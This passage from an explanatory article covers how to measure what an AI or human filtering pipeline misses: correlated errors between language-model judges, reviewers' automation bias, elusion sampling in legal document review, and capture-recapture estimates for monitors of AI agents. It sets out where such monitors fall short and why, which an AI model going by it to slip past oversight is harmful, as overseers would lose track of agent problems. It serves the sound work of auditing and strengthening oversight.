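A true report has to get through every stage of a pipeline to be found, so the stages' sensitivities multiply. If a filter passes 90% of true reports and the reviewers recognise 85% of the ones they receive, the organisation finds 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of all true reports. It misses nearly a quarter, although neither stage looks bad on its own. A third stage at 90% would reduce the total to 69%.

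The 76.5% is exact if the organisation measured the 85% on reports that the filter had passed. If the 85% comes from a test on unfiltered reports, multiplying assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* says that medical researchers commonly make the same assumption about medical tests, partly because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' results depend on one another.

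Some true reports are probably hard for both the filter and the reviewers to recognize. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that, in such a situation, a second test does better on cases the first one passed and worse on cases it rejected. When the stages run in series, this increases the share of true reports that the pipeline finds. If the reviewers would have missed every true report that the filter discards, the pipeline finds 85% of true reports, as many as the reviewers would find alone. If the filter and the reviewers never miss the same report, it finds 75%.

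*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses this arrangement in cockpits and control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts an operator who then checks the data. Designers usually choose the cut-off that gives the best detection and false alarm rates for the alarm alone. The paper shows that the best cut-off for the alarm and operator together is different and depends on the operator's workload.

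The earlier example of a filter with a d′ of 2 and a cut-off halfway between the averages shows why. The filter and reviewers with 85% sensitivity together find about 72% of true reports. Lowering the cut-off by one standard deviation raises this to 83% if the reviewers' sensitivity stays the same, but they receive about three times as many false reports. If the longer queue reduces their sensitivity to 73%, the gain disappears.

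### Two filters when either can pass a report

An organisation can also run two filters in parallel and discard a report only if both reject it. If each filter misses 20% of true reports and their errors are independent, both miss 20% × 20% = 4%. If their errors are related, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The chance that both filters miss a true report is m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)), where m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses among true reports. If a miss counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the second term is the covariance of the two filters' misses, which equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. When both miss rates are 20%, each standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. A correlation of 0.6 then gives a covariance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, so both filters miss 0.04 + 0.096 = 13.6% of true reports.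 The second filter catches only 32% of the true reports the first one missed, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives formulas for combining tests in series and in parallel. The same covariance appears in both, raising sensitivity in series and lowering it in parallel. Shared errors therefore matter most when an organisation adds a second filter to catch reports the first one misses.

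*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which patients take a bowel cancer test twice. One test finds 90% of cancers. Two would find 99% if their errors were independent, 94.5% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 92.2% if it were 0.75. In real data, the first test found nine of ten cancers and the second missed the same one, so repeating the test found no more cancers, and it gave false alarms to another 48 of the 1,299 people without cancer. The estimated correlation was 0.67, though ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate.

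### How far models share their mistakes

Buying the second model from a different company does less to make the two models' errors independent than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

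Neither result gives ρ directly. Two filters that both wrongly discard a report have made the same mistake, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong at once. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues is closer to filtering. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Not all of these rejections were misses, because some applicants were presumably unsuitable and good models should agree on rejecting them.

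*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured correlations between the errors of newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, they were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On another 300 pairs, the correlation was 0.60. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

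Adding many models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.39. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), the nine models provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the 51 may be matters of opinion, but a unanimous vote to discard a report is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

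For filters, the best evidence comes from paper screening, where researchers can count the relevant papers that both screeners missed. The table is calculated from counts in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, the study by Sanghera and colleagues, and the 2020 experiment with volunteer screeners.

| First screener | Second screener | Missed by the first | Missed by both | First's misses that the second found | Correlation |
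|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, run again | 17% | 13% | 27% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 6% | 35% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | Four assistants sharing the work | 17% | 6% | 64% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | The leader of the review | 17% | 3% | 84% | About 0 |
| A volunteer | Another volunteer | 13% | 2.5% | 81% | 0.06 |

A person caught far more of a model's misses than another model did. The figures for joint misses in the GPT-5.4 rows are somewhat too low, because nobody checked papers that all four of the original screening workflows had rejected. The leader's result may also look better than it should, because the leader later decided which full papers were eligible.

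People's errors can be close to random. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes experiments in which people look for a letter T among Ls and miss it 5% to 10% of the time. Missing the T once tended not to change the chance of missing it in the same picture again. A second look is valuable after a lapse of attention, but it helps less when the reviewer lacked the knowledge to recognise the problem.

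### When a second model is worth its cost

A second model that can pass reports the first filter rejected will also pass some false ones, which adds to reviewers' work. An organisation could instead lower the first filter's cut-off until it adds the same amount of work. The table compares the two options for a first filter that misses 8% of true reports and passes 8% of false ones. The figures are based on the error rates and correlations from Hossain and colleagues, on the assumption that these apply equally to true and false reports and that the scores have equal spreads.

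| Second model | True reports missed by both | False reports passed by either | Missed by the first filter alone, with a cut-off that passes as many false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 0.6% | 15% | 3.7% |
| Equally good, correlation 0.56 | 4.8% | 11% | 5.5% |
| Wrong 34% of the time, correlation 0.07 | 3.6% | 38% | 0.6% |

If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would be well worth paying for. At the correlation measured between leading models, adding it barely beats lowering the cut-off, which costs nothing to run. A weak second model recovers slightly more true reports than a strong one, but it passes so many false reports that lowering the cut-off would work much better. Greater independence alone doesn't make a panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel's effective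 number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority vote was still less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% versus 93.3%).

Lowering the cut-off recovers only borderline reports. If a new kind of problem scores like an ordinary false report, the organisation needs a different kind of check, such as reproducing the fault or looking at network logs. Both an AI filter and human reviewers missed the Android driver bug, which depended on the range of a number, and a program can calculate that range. A second model can also help if it receives different information, such as an agent's commands without its reasoning.

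Before buying a second model, the most useful test is to give it true reports that the first one discarded. If it finds only about a quarter of them, as the second run of GPT-5.4 did, the money would probably be better spent on human reading. Using the second model to audit the first one's discards has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that when models graded less accurate models, they overrated them, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake.

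### Why reviewers miss more when true reports are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when a target was present 50% of the time, 16% when it was present 10% of the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time. Many later experiments have found the same effect. The main explanation is that when people expect to find nothing, they raise their own cut-off for reporting a target and stop searching sooner. False alarms usually also become less common.

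In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts miss more cancers at work because cancers are rare there. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening workload. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work.

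Prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real. They also discuss a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change the area under radiologists' ROC curve. Readers could still have missed more at low prevalence, because a reader who only raises the cut-off for calling a case abnormal stays on the same curve. A reanalysis found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed in a way consistent with a raised cut-off.

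Because of the prevalence effect, a filter can help reviewers find more true reports even though it discards some. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are true, and reviewers miss targets at the rates in the 2005 experiment. Without a filter, they miss 30 and find 70. A filter that passes 90 true reports and 810 false ones raises prevalence in the queue from 1% to 10%, so reviewers miss 16% of the 90 and find 76. At that prevalence, a filter would help if it discarded less than about 17% of true reports. These experiments all used images, so the effect could be larger or smaller for bug reports or transcripts.

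People who audit the discard pile have the opposite problem, because only ten of its 9,100 reports in this example are true, or about 0.1%. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If auditors did as badly, they would find about three of the ten true reports, and the filter would seem to miss less than a third as many as it does. Auditors may be more careful than people playing a game, but their count is still likely to be too low.

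The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In the breast screening simulation in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting fake targets improved detection but almost tripled false alarms, to about 20%. That rate would be too high for a screening programme, but it may be acceptable in an audit of a few hundred discarded reports, where a false alarm only means that a second person has to read the report.

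### Reviewers who see the model's verdict first

Human reviewers are a good safeguard against the filter's mistakes only if they form their own opinions. Suppose a model wrongly recommends closing 20% of true reports, and an analyst who reads every recommendation can overrule it. If the analyst judges independently and also misses 20%, the pair misses 4%. If half the time the analyst accepts the recommendation without thinking, the pair misses 12%.

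Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Requiring some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made them accept more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference. The participants were online workers, not specialists, but the result suggests a simple improvement. If an analyst can accept the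 filter's closure of a report with one click but must write a justification to overturn it, the organisation should make the two equally easy.

Letting the reviewer do more research doesn't necessarily help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong. In another experiment, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. A fluent summary might be risky for similar reasons. Liu and Gao cite work in which fluent AI assistance gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. They also cite evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A filter that points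 to the decisive line of code should therefore be safer than one that writes a persuasive paragraph.

Ignoring the model can also reduce accuracy. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

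Asking reviewers to judge a report before they see the model's verdict seems to be the best compromise. Liu and Gao cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance on the model, and reviewers can still use the verdict afterwards to catch what they overlooked. To benefit fully, an organisation should record the first judgement and keep any report that either the reviewer or the model marked as true. Otherwise, a reviewer who was right at first may defer to a confident but wrong verdict.

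The same precaution applies when the second reviewer is a model. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening stage could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Elastic's second review avoids this problem by assessing each bug report before reading the first analysis. A second model that starts from the first model's conclusion would probably share even more of its mistakes than the correlations above suggest.

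## Estimating how many true reports were discarded

An organisation that reviews only the reports its filter passes has no record of the true reports it discarded. If it calculates sensitivity from the reviewed reports, it will always get 100%, because every true report it knows about is one the filter passed. In practice, staff reopen a few discarded reports after a complaint or by chance, which brings the figure below 100%, but it is still too high. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors are much more likely to verify a positive test result than a negative one.

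Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people are scanned for cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to everyone whose scan looks abnormal, and most of these patients have one, as do a few people with normal scans.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100 | 400 |
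| People who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found by biopsy | 50 | 5 |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 67% | 12.5% |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed correcting this kind of estimate by applying each group's biopsy results to everyone in the group, as in the last row. With that correction, the scan caught an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

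The correction assumes that the people who had a biopsy were typical of their group. Reopened bug reports probably aren't typical of all discarded reports, since staff mostly reopen the ones whose senders make a good case. Applying the share of reopened reports that turned out to be true to all discarded reports would overestimate how many true reports were discarded.

A few missed cases can also change the corrected sensitivity a lot. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no misses. A single miss would have reduced the figure to 70%.

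Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from the late 1970s, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias.

### Reading a random sample of the discards

Choosing discarded reports at random makes the sample representative of the whole discard pile. Lawyers call checking such a sample an elusion test. In US lawsuits, each side must search its files for documents relevant to the case and hand them over, and AI increasingly decides which ones are relevant. Elusion is the false omission rate, the share of discarded documents that were relevant.

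Suppose a filter has discarded 100,000 reports, and reviewers have confirmed 400 true ones among those it passed. Auditors read 3,000 random discards and find no true ones, but the sample could have missed some. If a share p of the discards is true, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With 95% confidence, the discards therefore include at most about 100 true reports, and the filter's sensitivity is at least about 400/500, or 80%.

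| Discards read, none of them true | False omission rate at most | Misses at most | Sensitivity at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 80% |
| 14,250 | 0.02% | 21 | 95% |

An organisation that read only 300 discards and found nothing could not rule out that the filter had lost most of the true reports.

One person would need about seven months to read 14,250 discards at five minutes each. An exact calculation, based on the hypergeometric distribution, reduces the number of discards to read to about 12,700, because auditors never draw the same report twice. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* uses this calculation to decide when people screening research papers can stop.

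Even a very good filter may fail such a test. A filter with 99% sensitivity would have discarded about four true reports, and a sample of 14,250 would include at least one of them about half the time. If the sample contains one true report, the lower bound on sensitivity drops to 92%, and auditors would need to read about 22,500 reports and find no more than one true report to show 95% sensitivity. An organisation should therefore plan for a larger sample than the rule of three suggests.

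These bounds also assume that auditors recognise every true report they read, although people often overlook rare cases. If the auditors recognise only half, their 3,000 reads provide as much evidence as 1,500 reads without errors, and the guaranteed sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%. The organisation can measure the share they recognise by mixing known true reports into the sample.

### How lawyers validate AI document review

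Lawyers have argued about these tests for more than a decade. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, explains how to run one. Three of the five authors work at Relativity, which sells AI review software, but the article shows that software with a low elusion rate can still miss many of the relevant documents. In one example, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant. Reviewers read 1,500 of the documents the software discarded and find ten relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. That implies about 3,290 misses and a recall of only 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%.

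Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that the people reading the sample not know how the software classified each document. Afterwards they can recheck the documents where they and the software disagreed, but they should log every verdict they change. The sample should also be separate from any documents used to tune the software.

The strictest recent agreement is a protocol that both sides negotiated in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a California case. The court entered it in July 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). The protocol requires a sample of the documents the AI excluded, large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which is about 2,400 documents by the usual cautious formula. It also sets an expected elusion rate of no more than 3%.

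The 3% limit on elusion may be much weaker than it looks. If 10% of the documents are relevant and the AI discards 90% of all documents, an elusion rate of 3% means it discarded 27% of the relevant ones. If only 2% are relevant, an AI that discarded every document would have an elusion rate of 2% and would pass. A limit on the miss rate would avoid this problem, but checking it would require reading more documents.

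Courts don't always require even this much. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided a week earlier in the same district, LinkedIn had let a generative AI tool make the final decisions on relevance, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates. According to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026), the court refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over. Two days later, in a case between the Federal Trade Commission and Uber, another judge in the district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of training documents that reviewers had marked as not relevant.

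LinkedIn had also used 25 search terms to narrow the documents before the AI reviewed any, so a sample of the AI's discards would contain none of the documents the search terms had excluded. The law firm Sidley describes a broader elusion test from a patent case, which sampled both the documents that matched no search term and those that people had judged irrelevant. An organisation that filters bug reports should likewise sample from all the reports that never led to action, including those a spam filter removed before the AI model ran.

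Human reviewers may also have rejected relevant documents that the software passed. For this reason, *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from the professional association ACEDS, warns that sampling only the unreviewed documents can overestimate recall. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost* describes how a 2018 antitrust case about chicken producers dealt with this by sampling 500 documents accepted as relevant, 500 that a person had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. An expert on the case then read all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

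### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

People who see only a search's results can greatly overestimate what share of the relevant documents it found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested an IBM keyword search system on about 40,000 documents that a company had gathered to defend itself in a lawsuit. Two of the company's lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals ran the searches and revised them until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed they included more than 75% of the relevant documents.

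Blair and Maron then sent the lawyers samples of documents that the searches had not returned, without telling them that these were samples. Across the 40 requests they measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, with a range of 3% to 79%.

The lawyers' confidence is understandable, since 79% of the documents they received were relevant. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), a later account of the experiment, attributes their mistake to what Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance", in which searchers who find plenty of useful material assume they have missed little. A security team whose AI filter delivers a queue full of real vulnerabilities could easily make the same mistake.

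For most requests, less than 2% of the documents were relevant, so Blair and Maron would have had to read too many documents if they had sampled the whole collection at random. Instead, they sampled documents that partly matched a search. If a search had required four terms, they sampled documents that contained some of the four but not all. They did not sample documents that contained none of the terms, some of which may have been relevant, so the searches found at most 20% of the relevant documents, apart from sampling error.

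Blair warns that a careless evaluator who searches for misses in the wrong places will find few of them and report a high recall, making the system look better than it is.

### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

Auditors can use the filter's scores to find discarded reports just below the cut-off and sample these more heavily than the rest. They can then correct for the oversampling by weighting each sampled report by the inverse of its chance of selection.

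Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 discards scored just below the cut-off and the other 90,000 scored much lower. Auditors read 2,000 of the first group, so each report they read stands for five. They also read 1,000 of the second group, where each report stands for 90. If they find 12 true reports near the cut-off and one far below it, they should estimate 60 misses in the first group and 90 in the second, so the one far below the cut-off adds more to the estimate than the other 12 combined.

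Sampling from each score band can require much less reading than ordinary random sampling. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation in which reviewers read 60 items from each of ten bands. The standard deviation of the recall estimate was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for ordinary random sampling, which would have needed about six times as many items to be as precise.

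The saving depends on how auditors choose which reports to read. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) found that splitting items into groups by the model's predictions gave estimates no better than random sampling, with anywhere from 100 to 600 labelled items. With 100 items, giving higher-scoring items a greater chance of selection reduced the error to about an eighth.

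A poor filter doesn't bias the estimate as long as auditors sample every band. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes this method for online platforms, points out that people still make the final judgement on each item. Uninformative scores only make the estimate less precise.

Skipping the lowest scores is much more dangerous, because auditors would never see new kinds of true report that score like ordinary false ones. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) uses a cheap model to sort database records before a better one checks a sample. So that low-scoring records can still be selected, it combines a sampling rule that favours high-scoring records with one that gives every record the same minimum chance of selection.

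The low scores also limit what an audit can guarantee. If the auditors in the example had found no true reports among the 1,000 low-scoring ones they read, their best estimate would have been 60 misses, for a sensitivity of 87%. But by the rule of three, the other 90,000 could still contain 270 true reports, which would lower sensitivity to about 55%. An organisation that worries mainly about true reports the filter confidently rejected should mostly read reports that scored far below the cut-off, even though most of them will be worthless.

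### Planting known cases

Sampling discards takes so much reading because true reports are rare. An organisation can avoid this by adding known true reports to the incoming stream and counting how many the filter passes. If it adds 59 and the filter passes them all, it can be about 95% confident that sensitivity is at least 95% for reports of that kind, because a filter with 95% sensitivity would pass all 59 only about 5% of the time. Sampling required reading 14,250 discarded reports to reach the same confidence.

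A filter may catch a larger share of planted reports than of real ones. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns of a similar problem in medicine, called spectrum bias, in which patients recruited because they are already known to have a disease often have more clear-cut disease than those doctors see in practice. Invented reports may also be too easy, since whoever writes them will probably make them recognisable. If a filter catches 98% of reports that resemble the planted ones but only half of a subtler kind, and the subtler kind makes up 30% of true reports, its real sensitivity is 84%.

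Real cases are better, but true reports that the filter has already passed are a poor test, because it would presumably pass most of them again. An organisation learns more from cases that reached it some other way, such as flaws its own engineers found or incidents noticed because of the damage they caused. Reports from before the filter was installed are also useful, if people read everything then. The planted reports should vary in style as much as real ones do, and nobody should have used them to adjust the filter's prompt.

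Planted cases can also test the rest of the pipeline. If the filter flags 57 of 60 but reviewers receive only 40, cases are being lost between the filter and the reviewers. If reviewers receive all 57 and dismiss 15, the organisation needs to improve its human review.

### Comparing two independent channels

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. If a quarter of a later catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for true reports that an organisation finds through two separate channels. If the filter finds n₁ of them, the other channel finds n₂ and both find m, the estimated total is:

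N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The filter's estimated sensitivity, n₁/N, equals m/n₂, the share of the other channel's cases that the filter also found. Suppose a monitor flags 60 real problems among an organisation's AI agents, employees report 20, and 15 problems appear in both sets. The estimated total is 60 × 20 / 15 = 80, so the monitor's estimated sensitivity is 60/80, or 75%. Together the two channels found 65 different problems, so they both missed about 15.

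When a monitor has flagged every case that employees reported, as OpenAI's did, m equals n₂ and the formula gives a sensitivity of 100%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, a monitor with a sensitivity of only 74% would still have had a 5% chance of flagging them all, so the miss rate could be as high as 26%. The monitor would have to flag 59 out of 59 to lower that limit to 5%.

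Even 59 would be good evidence only if the two channels were independent, and they rarely are. Suppose 40 of 100 problems are conspicuous and 60 are subtle. The monitor catches 38 of the conspicuous ones and 24 of the subtle ones, so its true sensitivity is 62%. Employees report 20 of the conspicuous problems and none of the subtle ones. The monitor will have caught about 19 of those 20, so its sensitivity appears to be 95%. The formula then gives a total of about 65 problems, which leaves out more than a third of the real ones.

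If employees don't bother to report anything that has already triggered an alert, the overlap will instead be too small and the monitor will look worse than it is. A good second channel should detect problems by different means and be unaffected by what the monitor flagged. Network logs may meet these conditions better than employees' reports do.

### What appeals can reveal

Appeals can't be used in the formula in the same way as other channels, because senders appeal only when the filter has discarded their report, so appeals never overlap with the true reports that the filter passed. The number of successful appeals is only a minimum for the number of misses. If 30 appeals succeed, there were about 50 misses if 60% of senders with a wrongly discarded report appeal successfully, and about 300 if only 10% do.

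Auditors can estimate what percentage of misses appeals catch by checking a random sample of discards. Suppose they find ten true reports in the sample, and four of them had already been successfully appealed. Appeals then catch about 40% of misses, so 30 successful appeals imply that about 75 true reports were discarded. This is capture-recapture again, with a sample that is independent of the appeals because auditors chose it at random. With only ten true reports in the sample, the total could be anywhere from about 45 to 180.

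The sample alone would have given an estimate of the misses, but the appeals are useful between audits. The organisation can multiply each month's successful appeals by 2.5 to get a rough count of its misses. This stops working if senders become more or less likely to appeal. Appeals may fall because the filter has improved, or because researchers have given up on the programme.

Senders need to notice that their report was closed and have some grounds for objecting. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* were in a particularly weak position because they had to show that something was wrong before they could see LinkedIn's error rates. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), the only deficiency they could point to was that the search had produced 204,444 documents, and the court did not accept a count alone as evidence. Agents' transcripts have no senders to object,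 so a lack of appeals is no evidence that a monitor missed few transcripts.

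## Choosing the cut-off

With a good audit, an organisation can estimate how many true reports its filter discards. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a missed report does and how much more reviewers would have to read to prevent one.

### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs r, a miss costs L, and reviewers recognise a share s of the true reports they read. Take a report that has a probability p of being true. If the filter discards it, the expected loss is pL. If the filter passes it, the organisation pays r for the review and still loses (1 − s)pL on average, because the reviewer may not recognise it. Passing is cheaper when r + (1 − s)pL < pL, which simplifies to:

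p > r / (sL)

If a review takes one hour, a miss is as bad as losing 200 hours, and reviewers recognise 90% of true reports, the threshold is 1 / (0.9 × 200), or 0.56%. The organisation should therefore read a report even if it is 99% likely to be worthless. If reviewers recognised only 45% of true reports, the threshold would rise to 1.1%, because there is less point in passing reports to people who are more likely to overlook the problem.

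L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but a rough guess will often do. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reports are true and the filter has a separation (d′) of 2. If a miss really loses 200 hours but the organisation guesses 100 or 400, the total hours spent on reading and lost to the filter's misses rise by less than 10%. The miss rate changes more, from 5% with the correct value to 10% with the low guess or 2% with the high one.

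The rule works only if the filter's scores are calibrated, so that they can serve as p.

### How falling prevalence raises the miss rate

The same rule can be written in terms of the evidence in the report and the prevalence, π. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times as common that score is among true reports as among false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a report is true equal the likelihood ratio times π / (1 − π), so the filter should pass a report when:

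likelihood ratio > r / (sL − r) × (1 − π) / π

With the costs above, the first factor is 1/179. At a prevalence of 2%, the second factor is 49, so the required ratio is 0.27. The filter should then pass even a score that is three times as common among false reports as among true ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the second factor is 999 and the required ratio is 5.6.

When true and false reports have equal spreads of scores, the best cut-off is k = d′/2 + ln(required ratio)/d′. The table applies this formula to a filter with a d′ of 2.

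| Prevalence | Best cut-off (k) | Miss rate | False reports passed | Reviews per 10,000 reports | True reports discarded per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.50 | 0.6% | 69% | 7,200 | 6 |
| 2% | 0.35 | 5% | 36% | 3,740 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 1.05 | 17% | 15% | 1,500 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1.86 | 44% | 3% | 320 | 4 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the cheapest policy discards almost half of the true reports, because true reports are so rare that finding the rest would take more hours of review than those reports are worth.

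Discarding a larger share of true reports may be acceptable if they have become rarer, but it is harder to accept if someone has flooded the queue with junk. Suppose an organisation still gets 200 true reports a month, but the number of false ones rises from 9,800 to 39,800. Prevalence falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the best cut-off now discards 34 true reports instead of 10, although the true reports are as good as ever. Reviewers also have to read about 6,000 reports instead of 3,740.

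### More reports than reviewers can read

The cost rule assumes that an organisation can always find the hours for a worthwhile review. Casey Ellis (2026), who helped build the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, describes in *Needle problem?* what happens when it can't. Ellis explains that Bugcrowd and many others designed their queues to almost never dismiss a real vulnerability, and still thinks that is right. A false alarm takes an hour, while a miss loses the bug and the goodwill of the researcher who found it, and the next person to find the bug may not report it to anyone.

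The queues gave every plausible report some of a skilled person's time, which worked only while plausible but wrong reports were rare. Ellis estimates that AI has multiplied both true and false reports by about ten. Obvious junk is quick to close, so most of the extra time goes to reports that look real and take an hour to rule out.

Taken literally, "never dismiss a real vulnerability" means that the cost L is infinite and the cut-off is zero, so people must read every report. Ellis's reasons for the principle suggest that L is high but finite, which would justify a very low cut-off above zero.

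The best numbers come from a talk by Microsoft's Joe Miller that Ellis attended. Microsoft's submissions have grown tenfold, to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist, so these reports take at least 2,400 hours a month, the work of about 16 full-time engineers. At a tenth of the volume, even the peak rate of 42% would have taken only about 420 hours a month.

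Microsoft's own posts are consistent with this account but don't confirm the figures. *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) describes several years of rising volume and a mixture of AI-driven prioritisation and human review. In April, *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026) put the number of reports at "thousands" a year, while 10,000 a month would be 120,000 a year. The talk may have counted more kinds of submission, or the post may have been vague. Other recipients have seen growth too. Dustin Childs of the security company TrendAI says in CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge* that its incoming reports had roughly tripled by April.

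If the talk's figures are right, a stricter filter would hardly help Microsoft, which needs faster reviews or more reviewers instead. About 76% of its reports lead to something, so even a low-scoring report has a fair chance of being true. With the costs above and a d′ of 2, the cost rule would discard only about 36 of the 2,400 empty reports each month. Many of the real bugs are presumably minor, so missing one may cost less than assumed, but even at ten hours per miss, the rule would discard only about a quarter of the empty reports.

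### What a fixed number of hours implies

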